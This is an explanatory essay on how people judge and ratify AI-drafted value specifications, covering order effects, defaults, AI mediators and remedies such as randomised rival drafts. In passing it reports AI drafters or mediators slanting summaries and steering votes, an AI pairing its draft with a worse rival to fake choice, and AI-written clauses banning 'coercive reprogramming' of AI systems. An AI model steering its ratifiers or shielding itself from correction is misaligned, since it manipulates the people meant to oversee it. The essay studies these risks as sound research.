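The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman used well-known moral dilemmas to test whether professional ethicists resist such influences better than other people do. In one, which they call Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path.

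Many philosophers justify treating the cases differently with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The man's death in Push is a means of stopping the boxcar, while the death in Switch is a side effect.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of moral cases changed philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that about 54% of philosophers rated two cases, Push and Switch, as morally equivalent in one order and 73% in the other. People who saw Push first tended to condemn both actions, while those who saw Switch first often accepted the switch and still condemned the push.

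At the end, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine itself. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports how the philosophers answered. In some comparisons, the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases about whether bad luck makes a person more blameworthy.

| Respondents | Endorsed the doctrine after an order that favours distinguishing the cases | Endorsed it after an order that favours equating them |
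|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, one pair of cases | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers, two pairs | 70% | 28% |
| Ethics specialists with PhDs, two pairs | 62% | 29% |

A majority vote of these philosophers would have ratified the doctrine after they read the cases in one order and rejected it after they read them in the other. They had all read the same cases, and most had presumably known the doctrine for years. Schwitzgebel's explanation is that the order influenced how many of them judged the cases, and they then endorsed whichever principle fitted their judgements.

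One commenter, Jeremy Pierce, objected that deriving principles from cases is a respectable way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is what drove the judgements, since few philosophers would accept the order of two examples as a reason to believe a principle.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes a follow-up study with 497 philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of them to reflect and consider other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This didn't reduce the effect of order on judgements about the cases. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue or said their opinions had been stable.

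The evidence about principles is weaker than the evidence about cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call their 2012 result on principles tentative. The order in which philosophers saw the cases affected their support for the doctrine of double effect and for a principle about moral luck, but not for one that distinguishes acts from omissions. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern.

An AI that explains a specification has to put its examples in some order, and that order may influence ratifiers. For example, clause 3 of the invented specification ranks honesty above personal choice. A ratifier might support it more readily after reading about a doctor who hides a mistake than after reading about a dying patient who asks for comforting lies. Choosing ethicists as ratifiers might not remove this influence.

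### When the text is openly someone else's

Choice blindness experiments deceive people about their own past answers, whereas an AI's proposal is normally labelled as the AI's. People ratifying it have no reason to think "I wrote this, so I must believe it". The 69% and 91% figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many people would approve a specification they disagree with.

People may even be more critical of a text they attribute to someone else. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* covers an experiment that reversed the usual trick. Participants wrote arguments about logic problems and later evaluated arguments supposedly written by other people, one of which was their own. More than half of those who believed the label rejected their own argument. However, the main analysis excluded the participants who noticed the trick, about half of the total. They tended to have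 done well on the problems, so the rest may have paid little attention.

The parallel is much closer if the AI presents its text as "your values, based on what you told us". Suppose a ratifier said in an interview that personal choice should come before honesty, and the summary reverses the two. Hall and colleagues made the same kind of change when they swapped personal integrity and welfare. The participants in the park had given their answers minutes earlier, while a ratifier might read the summary months after the interview. A ratifier who trusts the AI's record more than their own memory would have another reason to let the error stand. Researchers could measure how often this happens by planting altered clauses in the summaries.

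A specification for millions of people is different again, because it is meant to describe the public's values rather than one person's. People who notice a clause they disagree with can reasonably assume that others wanted it. They can't use their own earlier answers to check whether the AI summarised everyone else's views correctly.

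## What happened when people judged AI-drafted values and rules

No organisation appears to have held a public vote on a complete value specification written by an AI. In the closest exercises, people ranked sample answers, voted on separate statements, approved a chatbot's account of their values, judged statements an AI had written for their group, or chose between two finished drafts. Most organisers report high approval, but few measured how people would have judged a different text.

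### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and generated four answers to each. Three were meant to cover a realistic range of opinion, and one came from the model GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the answers to between five and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

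OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80% counts pairs of answers, guessing would score 50%. Four answers form six pairs, so the ranker and a typical participant would have put about five of the six in the same order. Participants judged the answers without reading the Spec, so its wording is unlikely to have anchored them. In this respect, the figure is better evidence than the agreement Schroeder and colleagues measured after annotators had seen GPT-4's labels.

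The 80% doesn't show that people would approve the Spec, because many different texts could produce similar rankings. The ranker had also learned from data on human preferences, so it might often have agreed with people without the Spec. If it would have scored 76% with no text and 79% with a rival text (both figures are invented), the Spec would have added four points over no text and one point over the rival. OpenAI published the 80% without either comparison. Knowing how often participants agreed with one another would also help, since no ranker can match everyone when people disagree.

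OpenAI next tried two methods of finding changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In the automated method, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed amendments and kept those that brought the ranker closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed amendments, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but it can handle far more people's responses.

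People who read an amendment might not accept it, even if it raises the ranker's score. The score depends on how one model interprets the new wording, and OpenAI warns that a different model could produce different results. The company's staff revised the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and set others aside. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not validate the final proposals with participants, so the public supplied evidence for the drafting but had no part in approving the text.

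### Public votes on separate statements

Members of the public did more of the drafting in the 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the roughly 1,000 participants also voted on one another's principles on the online platform Polis. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the public's constitution "largely self-generated".

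The original exercise began with statements supplied by the organisers, though. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) repeated it with 300 people and started the same way.

According to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the original participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the finished constitution had 75 clauses. Participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, so they typically judged only a small part of the others' statements. The organisers consolidated the statements into the constitution after the vote.

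About half of the values in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version was more likely than Anthropic's to describe behaviour people wanted rather than behaviour to avoid. If Anthropic had only asked the same people to approve its own text, they might well have done so, and nobody would have learned how their own version would differ. A model trained on the public's version did as well on tests of mathematics and language as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on nine social dimensions.

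Voting on separate statements can favour vague ones. Klingefjord and colleagues cite as examples "The AI should always do the right thing" and a clause telling the model to choose the response with the most good qualities. Almost anyone could approve these, but they leave the difficult decisions to whoever trains the model, or to the model itself.

### Values cards written by a chatbot

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get more specific answers by having GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply. GPT-4 asked follow-up questions about what the participant paid attention to when making such choices, then summarised the answers on a "values card", which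 the participant could edit until satisfied.

In this study, 97% of participants reached a card describing their values, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The interview let them state their views before they read the AI's version, and they were in a good position to check a description of their own values. But GPT-4 also generated the interview questions and determined what the summary left out.

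One participant first wrote that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. The interviewer then asked about the participant's own experiences and decisions. Under the highest-ranked card in the related group, "Faith-anchored personal growth", the chatbot should consider the girl's personal relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as progress from an ideological slogan to the underlying value. But someone who meant exactly what they first wrote might also feel represented by a card about faith, even though an AI following it might never give the advice they wanted.

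Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reproduce another exchange from the project. A participant said a woman considering abortion should get help from people who would explain the available medical support and not push her towards any choice. The chatbot replied that the participant seemed to value helping others make decisions that reflected their own values, leaving out the medical information. Moats and Ganguly reviewed ten participation projects that OpenAI funded, including this one, and argue that most assumed the aim was to extract abstract principles that people agree on.

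The procedure also came close to testing whether people would accept a card other than their own. When GPT-4 judged that a new card expressed the same value as an existing one, the participant saw the existing card instead of their own. Afterwards, 95% said the substituted card represented them well. This might mean that the cards were nearly identical, as intended, or that people are not very demanding about how their values are described. Showing some participants a card that differed in a known way would help separate these explanations.

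Another result is just as hard to interpret. Participants saw a mixture of cards written for their chosen question and for the other two, and selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their question. They selected 38.2% of the cards written for their question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations. The same figures would also result if people paid little attention to whether a card suited the question, although they clearly didn't approve every card.

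To combine the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so it was arguing for one side of the question participants had to decide. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that the size of this effect is unknown. A simple check would be to show another group an equally convincing story about the reverse change.

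The votes produced a "moral graph", a network of 85 values with 100 links from less wise values to wiser ones. Participants did not vote on the graph as a whole, but they saw where their own value had ended up, next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. Someone can think the position is fair without agreeing that the value ranked above theirs is better, although Klingefjord and colleagues at one point treat the 89% as evidence of such agreement.

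The results also depended on how the researchers chose to count votes. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, gives a value extra credit when it beats other highly rated values. Under this method, "Informed Autonomy", a value common among women who had considered an abortion, rose as more people took part. It slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes instead.

### The Habermas Machine

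In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Across several studies with a total of 5,734 people in Britain, small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants wrote their own opinions before seeing any AI draft.

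Each person first spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. One language model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose statements by simulating an election with the predicted rankings. Participants then rated and ranked several drafts, wrote criticisms of the winner and voted on revised versions. Finally, they chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

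Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. In three other samples, people preferred the revised statement to the first draft 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured the revision because they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a control experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that did not receive them. People gave higher rankings to the statements that used their criticisms, so their approval depended partly on content.

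The process also changed people's views. On average, the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed widened by about eight percentage points. In one sample, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator did not move closer together. In an exploratory analysis, views converged similarly when the winning statement came from a human mediator, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than the AI.

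In 66.6% of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. In 60.3%, they said their view had not changed. So participants must have given both answers in at least 27% of rounds. Perhaps the machine's statement was a better wording of views they already held, or perhaps they moved towards its wording without realising, as some participants in choice blindness experiments appear to do.

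Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%. To check whether the machine had influenced these changes, the researchers compared how far each group moved towards a position with how many of the statements the machine wrote for that group leaned the same way. The relationship was positive but weak enough to be due to chance. Because the test compares groups with one another, it could miss a slant shared by every group's statements.

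People can also endorse a group statement without holding the values in it. A follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. People might accept a statement on those terms but refuse to have an AI act on it for years.

### Comparisons between finished drafts

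Bell and colleagues' comparison of two AI-derived constitutions is the closest test so far of how people respond to different complete texts. Participants could not change either draft. Of the 51 participants, 41 (80%) preferred the new draft, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be from about 68% to 89%. When asked which draft should govern AI for the American public, 40 chose the new one and ten the old, with one tie.

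This preference for the new draft did not appear when people rated individual principles. They rated the old draft's principles significantly higher on fairness, one of the seven qualities they assessed. When people saw both drafts, factual accuracy was the most common reason for preferring the new one, but the principle about it ranked only tenth of 20 in the separate ratings.

The choice of draft affected how a model behaved. Bell and colleagues trained the same small language model on each constitution and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model trained on the new draft made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the model trained on the old one. The two versions performed almost equally well on a test of general knowledge. This is a small test of one model, but it suggests that differences people miss when they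 judge clauses separately can have serious consequences.

What a draft emphasises also depends on which model writes it. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes a simulated convention at which AI models from several developers wrote clauses for a constitution. Half of the clauses from Z-AI's model were about one theme, compared with 12% of those from GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model. DeepSeek and Gemini gave about 20% of their clauses to red lines and harm, compared with about 8% for Mistral and Z-AI. Some clauses protected AI systems, including a ban on "coercive reprogramming". When an organisation asks people to ratify one model's draft, its choice of model has already affected which themes the draft emphasises.

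| Exercise | Who drafted | What people saw or did first | What they could change | Main result | Was a different text tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec survey, 2025 | OpenAI staff wrote the Spec; a model and researchers proposed changes | Ranked sample answers | Nothing directly | About 80% agreement with a model's ranking | Amendments, but only against recorded rankings |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | The public, then the organisers | Read others' statements | Could add statements | About 50% overlap with Anthropic's text | Yes, in training models |
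| Moral graph, 2024 | GPT-4 | Answered interview questions | Their own card | 89.1% felt represented | Similar cards only |
| Habermas Machine, 2024 | A specialised AI system | Wrote their own opinions | Could criticise the draft | 56% preference over human mediators | Yes, several in each round |
| Two constitutions, 2026 | Language models | Read both drafts | Nothing | 80% preferred the new draft | Yes, two complete drafts |

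None of these exercises randomly gave people one of several complete value specifications and asked each group to approve or refuse it, and no published trial appears to have done so. Bell and colleagues' participants compared the texts, so their choices don't show how many would have accepted the less popular one if they had seen it alone.

### Whether an AI mediator can steer the result

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an AI that organises a discussion can influence its outcome, in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In groups of three, 879 people held five-minute discussions about how to divide real donations worth $7,200 among charities. One study compared AI facilitators based on three models. The other compared two ways of instructing a facilitator with having no facilitator.

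The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and this figure is the largest of many differences, so it likely overstates the typical effect. People preferred discussions with a facilitator, most often because they found them more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI had influenced the result, so ratifiers' confidence in an AI-run process would be poor evidence that the AI had not steered them.

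*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found less sign of steering. Some participants reflected on an issue with an AI's help before discussing it, others did a static version of the exercise, and a control group did neither. Opinions moved by similar amounts in all three groups (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points respectively), and the researchers take this as evidence that the AI did not systematically influence people. But the amounts could also be similar if one group moved towards a proposal and another moved away from it. The most extreme members of each group also ended up closer together after reflecting with the AI.

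An AI's influence can be useful when a question has a correct answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested 138 groups of three on a hiring problem that required members to pool their separate information to find the best candidate. An AI facilitator raised the share of groups that agreed on the best candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%, without knowing the answer or seeing the candidates' ratings. An AI could also help ratifiers share what they know about a specification's consequences. But it is harder to tell whether a group has reached the right answer on a question such as how much to discount future harms.

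AI summaries and edits can also introduce a slant without any discussion between the AI and the user. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The edited posts tended to lean in particular directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. If an AI makes similar changes when it condenses millions of comments into a specification, people may ratify a slanted text that is presented as a report of public opinion.

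Small changes can accumulate when people respond to one another's edited views. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by having each person repeatedly combine their original opinion with what they read from others. For a simple illustration, suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They give their original opinion a weight of 20% and other people's posts 80%, and an AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 1. Opinions settle at the value x that satisfies:

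x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1)

The solution is about 0.64. The eventual shift in opinion is therefore almost three times as large as the effect of one edit, which moves a post from 0.5 to 0.55. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar amplification in simulations on real social networks. They did not run a trial with people, who might notice or distrust the edits.

The organiser's instructions to the AI can also determine which position its text favours. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. Grok's explanations supported the author's position more often when the post opposed abortion than when it supported abortion rights. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions to the model. A similar line in the instructions for an AI drafter could affect a whole specification, and ratifiers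 who saw only the finished text could not find that line.

### Outside approval of the documents now in use

Claude helped write the current version of the constitution that governs it, which Anthropic published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks external reviewers for their contributions and feedback. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named external reviewers, including a Catholic priest and a bishop. Their role was to comment, and the acknowledgements do not describe any public vote or outside power to reject the text.

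OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a similar division of roles. Anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose changes, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes. The company reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026. If it followed the process described in March, the public could comment on the new version but only staff could approve it.

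Beltoft and colleagues use Arnstein's ladder to distinguish consultation from real power over a decision. Organisers can ignore the answers they get from consultation, but they must act on them if they share power. Beltoft and colleagues think organisers should say which they are offering, though they don't consider consultation illegitimate. By this standard, both companies consulted outsiders rather than sharing power with them. OpenAI, for example, set aside some of the changes that participants' preferences had suggested in its 2025 survey.

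## Procedures that keep the judges' own view, and how to test them

Most remedies for anchoring and default effects give ratifiers something besides the draft to judge it by. Researchers have tested these remedies mainly on other tasks, such as joining a pension plan or checking an AI's answers, so we can only infer how well they would work in a vote on values.

### Recording an answer before seeing the draft

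An organiser can ask ratifiers for their own answers first, as the Habermas Machine experiments did. Someone might write 0.5 for the weight on future harms before learning that the AI proposes 0.7. They then have a view to compare with the draft, and the organiser can measure how far the draft moves them. Researchers who study advice use a score called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

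If this ratifier settles on 0.6, the score is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its number. The score is undefined if their first answer was already 0.7, but then the draft can't have caused the agreement.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average score of about 0.3 in earlier research on advice, and 0.54 among family doctors who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help. In the paper's experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and time pressure increased its influence. The experts became more accurate overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct assessment in about 7% of cases. The researchers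 could count these cases only because they had first collected estimates made without the AI.

A recorded answer gives less protection when people aren't sure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% when they had been most confident. Only 27 people took part. If the pattern holds for values, ratifiers would mostly keep the answers they were sure of, such as those on honesty, but give up a weight of 0.5 that they had written because they had no better number. Asking how confident they are in each answer would show which ones they are likely to keep after seeing the AI's draft.

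This takes time, and people without a view may invent a number and then feel attached to it. Changing the layout is no substitute. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a page break between the anchor and the question made little or no difference.

### Requiring a choice

A default has no effect if everyone has to answer. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a large American financial company that, until November 1997, told new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its pension plan. It then replaced the form with a telephone number that employees could call to join. Three months after starting work, 69% of employees hired under the old system had joined, compared with 41% under the new one. The second group took 30 months to reach the same level as the first.

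Required choice therefore brought forward decisions that many people would eventually have made anyway. It doesn't seem to have made them careless, because savings rates were more predictable among people who had to choose immediately. But Carroll and colleagues note that this could also mean these people gave less thought to their own circumstances.

About 5% of employees never returned the form, and the company quietly treated them as having declined. A ratification also needs a rule for people who don't respond, and counting them as neither for nor against would avoid bringing back a default. Requiring an answer also makes people spend time on a question they may not feel qualified to answer.

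The draft still influences ratifiers when it is no longer the default. The same paper describes a scheme called Quick Enrollment, in which employees who had not joined their pension plan received a postcard with a savings rate and an investment already chosen, which they only had to sign and return. Schemes of this kind raised membership by 10 to 25 percentage points, even though anyone who did nothing stayed out. A compulsory yes-or-no vote on one finished specification makes it similarly easy to say yes. For clause 4, an empty box where ratifiers write their own weight is the closest equivalent to a choice without a default.

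### The work of objecting

The effort required to object can affect how many people do. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. In fact, the researchers had written the figures and planted errors in some of them. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one.

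Participants who had to type a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, which left their overall accuracy slightly higher (68% against 66%). This advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between participants.

Many consultations ask objectors to propose better wording. If these results carry over, that rule would discourage sound objections as well as groundless ones, and the organiser would see only that fewer objections came in. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge what is wrong and another correct it. A ratifier could then reject a proposed weight of 0.7 without having to defend an alternative such as 0.5.

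Paying people to be careful may not help. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only £0.75. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a payment scheme designed to discourage overreliance on AI reduced it among 180 people. Both schemes require knowing the right answers, and nobody knows them for a value specification.

People with less favourable attitudes to AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. A panel of only AI enthusiasts would probably approve more flawed clauses than a mixed one.

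### Rival drafts and separate clauses

Publishing two or more drafts shows ratifiers what the AI could have written instead, and Bell and colleagues' comparison of two constitutions suggests that this matters. But an AI that writes all the drafts could steer the vote by pairing one with an obviously worse text, so that ratifiers only appear to have a real choice. Separate drafters who don't know each other's work would be safer. Each extra draft also adds reading time, so an organiser might offer two full texts with a list of the clauses that differ.

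Voting clause by clause avoids bundling, but the parts people approve may not fit together. Suppose a specification has three clauses about floods:

1. Give harms fifty years from now a weight of at least 0.7.
2. Build every sea wall whose weighted benefits exceed its cost.
3. Do not spend more on sea walls than we do now.

Suppose also that a weight of 0.7 would justify many new walls, while a low weight would justify hardly any. The public consists of three equal groups, each with a consistent view:

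| Group | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants many more walls | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cares about the future but wants a fixed budget | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives the future little weight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

When people vote on each clause separately, they can approve a text that tells the AI to build walls but not to pay for them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it can happen even if every voter is careful and consistent. Someone then has to decide which clause takes priority, and if the AI does, it makes a decision that was meant for the voters. A final vote on the whole text, which Ginsburg and Álvarez recommended for Chile's Convention, would at least give people a chance to notice the conflict.

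Research on how people check an AI's work suggests another drawback. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports that breaking a difficult task into visible steps could help people resist misleading advice, but that people who made a mistake at one step could then rely too little on an AI that was right. Someone who misreads clause 2 might similarly reject a sound clause 3 that depends on it.

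### Asking for reasons against

Warnings do little to reduce anchoring. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) cite research in which people showed the effect even when they knew about it and knew which way it would push them. Mussweiler and his colleagues tried asking people for counterarguments instead. If an anchor works by bringing supporting reasons to mind, thinking of opposing reasons should weaken it.

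An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel to the workplaces of 60 car mechanics and dealers and asked each what it was worth. He told some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, and others 5,000. Half of the experts first had to list reasons why his figure might be wrong, and it then influenced their estimates less. In another experiment, people estimated a Republican's chance of winning the next presidential election after considering a number taken from their social security number. The number had no significant effect on those who had first given a reason why the chance might differ from it.

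The method also works on opinions. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested it on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. It corrected bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. It worked both when the researchers gave explicit instructions and when they used materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. A rival draft might also make that possibility more noticeable.

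A ballot could therefore ask for one reason why 0.7 might be too high and one why it might be too low. Asking for only one of these would push answers in that direction, and if 0.7 is a good number, arguing against it could lead people away from it. More general prompts may be too weak. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that reflective questions made people think more critically about an AI's suggestions, but that people still tended to follow wrong ones.

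### The reversal test on one number

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias in arguments about changing a quantity, such as human intelligence or lifespan. The test is to ask someone who thinks an increase would be bad whether a decrease would be good. If they reject both, they should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Only a few of the many values such a quantity can take are best, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

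The same questions work for a number in a draft. Suppose a ratifier approves a weight of 0.7 in clause 4, which justifies spending up to $70 million on the sea wall in the earlier example. The organiser asks whether 0.8, which would justify $80 million, would be worse, then asks the same about 0.6 and $60 million. A ratifier who thinks both are worse should have a reason that doesn't depend on 0.7 being the number in the draft. One who thinks all three are fine is approving a range.

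There can be good reasons to reject both changes. Bostrom and Ord accept that the size of the human heart relative to the body is probably close to ideal, because natural selection would have weeded out worse ratios. An AI that searched for the weight people would endorse after careful thought might likewise have found roughly the right one. But they also point out that evolution favours reproduction, which isn't the same as well-being. If the AI instead searched for the weight most likely to win approval, the comparison gives no reason to think 0.7 is best.

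Another good reason to keep the existing weight is the cost of change, for instance if engineers have already designed sea walls around it. Bostrom and Ord added a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with such reasons. Suppose a software fault makes the AI treat every weight as 0.1 lower than the specification says. Engineers raise the written weight from 0.7 to 0.8 so that the AI still acts on 0.7. Years later the fault is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, the AI will start to act on 0.8. A ratifier who would then leave the weight at 0.8 has a reason to think 0.8 was better all along. If the ratifier would go to the trouble of changing it back, they really do seem to prefer 0.7.

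The test works best with small steps. Someone who prefers 0.7 to both 0.1 and 1 has less need to justify that preference, since the best number could easily lie in such a wide range. The test can't be applied to a priority order, and it requires a separate interview for each number. Bostrom and Ord argue for the test on logical grounds and offer no experiment showing that it makes people less biased.

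### Saying who drafted the text

Ratifiers could also be told who wrote the draft, what the drafter values and how the procedure might influence them, but telling people about an influence rarely weakens it.

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, in *'Fear of the Light'*, pooled 114 results from 21 publications, with 20,988 participants, that compared disclosed nudges with undisclosed ones. Nearly all the results concerned defaults, and disclosure changed the effect by an average of only 0.04 standard deviations. This suggests that governments can disclose their defaults without making them much less effective, but also that disclosure does little to protect a ratifier's judgement. However, the effects varied widely between studies, and only two of the publications tested a meaningful nudge in a real setting.

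Showing people an AI's values may do more to reduce their reliance on it. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts with an AI that suggested continuations. Some saw a bar chart of the AI's values, based on its answers to 15 questions from an international survey. The AI's suggestions made up 36.4% of the text when people saw no chart and 23.8% when they saw it before writing.

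Two other groups answered the same survey questions themselves before they saw the AI's values, and one of these groups saw the two sets of answers side by side. Neither relied on the AI significantly less than people who saw no chart. This casts some doubt on the first remedy, since recording one's own values and comparing them with the AI's should have helped most. But each group had only 34 to 40 people, and the main analysis counted each person's two texts separately, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

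The experiment measured how much of the AI's wording people used, and they may have become wary of good and bad suggestions alike. Most of the suggestions didn't express the values in the chart. Disclosure takes little effort, but someone has to check it, because when an AI describes its own values, ratifiers have to trust another text that it wrote.

### Giving random groups different drafts

An organiser can test whether any of these remedies work in a trial before the real vote. The most direct trial randomly divides people into two groups, gives each group a materially different specification, and asks everyone to accept or refuse the one they see. The second group's answers show how the first group would probably have responded to the other specification.

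Suppose draft A puts honesty before personal choice and gives future harms a weight of 0.7. Draft B reverses the priority and sets the weight at 0.3. In the trial, 88% of the first group accept A and 80% of the second accept B. Because chance decided who saw which draft, the groups should be alike, and each result is an estimate for everyone. So 12% of people would refuse A and 20% would refuse B. Even if these are entirely different people, they make up only 32% of the total. At least 68% would therefore have accepted whichever draft they saw. In general:

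share who would accept either draft ≥ acceptance of A + acceptance of B − 100%

The share can't exceed 80% either, since everyone in it accepts B. The true division lies between these two extremes:

| Response | Smallest possible overlap | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept either | 68% | 80% |
| Would accept only A | 20% | 8% |
| Would accept only B | 12% | 0% |
| Would refuse both | 0% | 12% |

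An organisation that ran only the first half of this trial could announce 88% support for draft A, but the full trial shows that at most 20% of people would accept A and refuse its opposite, draft B. The acceptance rate for A is only 1.1 times the rate for B. If B is a draft that people ought to refuse, this ratio can be compared with the one for the lenient ratifiers in the earlier calculation, which was about the same.

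The 68% estimate has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points with 500 people in each group, and about 14 points with 50 in each. The formula is uninformative when the two rates add up to less than 100%. For example, acceptance rates of 55% and 40% could come from entirely separate sets of people.

The groups can stop being comparable if people discuss the drafts with each other, or if more people drop out before voting on one draft than on the other. Calculating the result twice, once counting dropouts as refusals and once excluding them, would show how much they affect the result. The design differs from the consistent-chooser method used for pensions, which changes the default but keeps the options the same.

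Many of the 68% might prefer A but find B tolerable, so the trial is more revealing when B contains something that most people would reject on reflection and was written by somebody other than the AI. Organisers can also use the trial to compare procedures. If recording answers first cut acceptance of B from 80% to 50% and left A at 88%, that would be good evidence that this step helped people tell the drafts apart.

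### Planting altered clauses

A second test checks whether people notice when a draft contradicts them. Participants answer questions about their values. Some weeks later they receive a specification that supposedly reflects their answers, but a few of its clauses are the opposite of what they said. The organiser counts how many of these clauses they reject.

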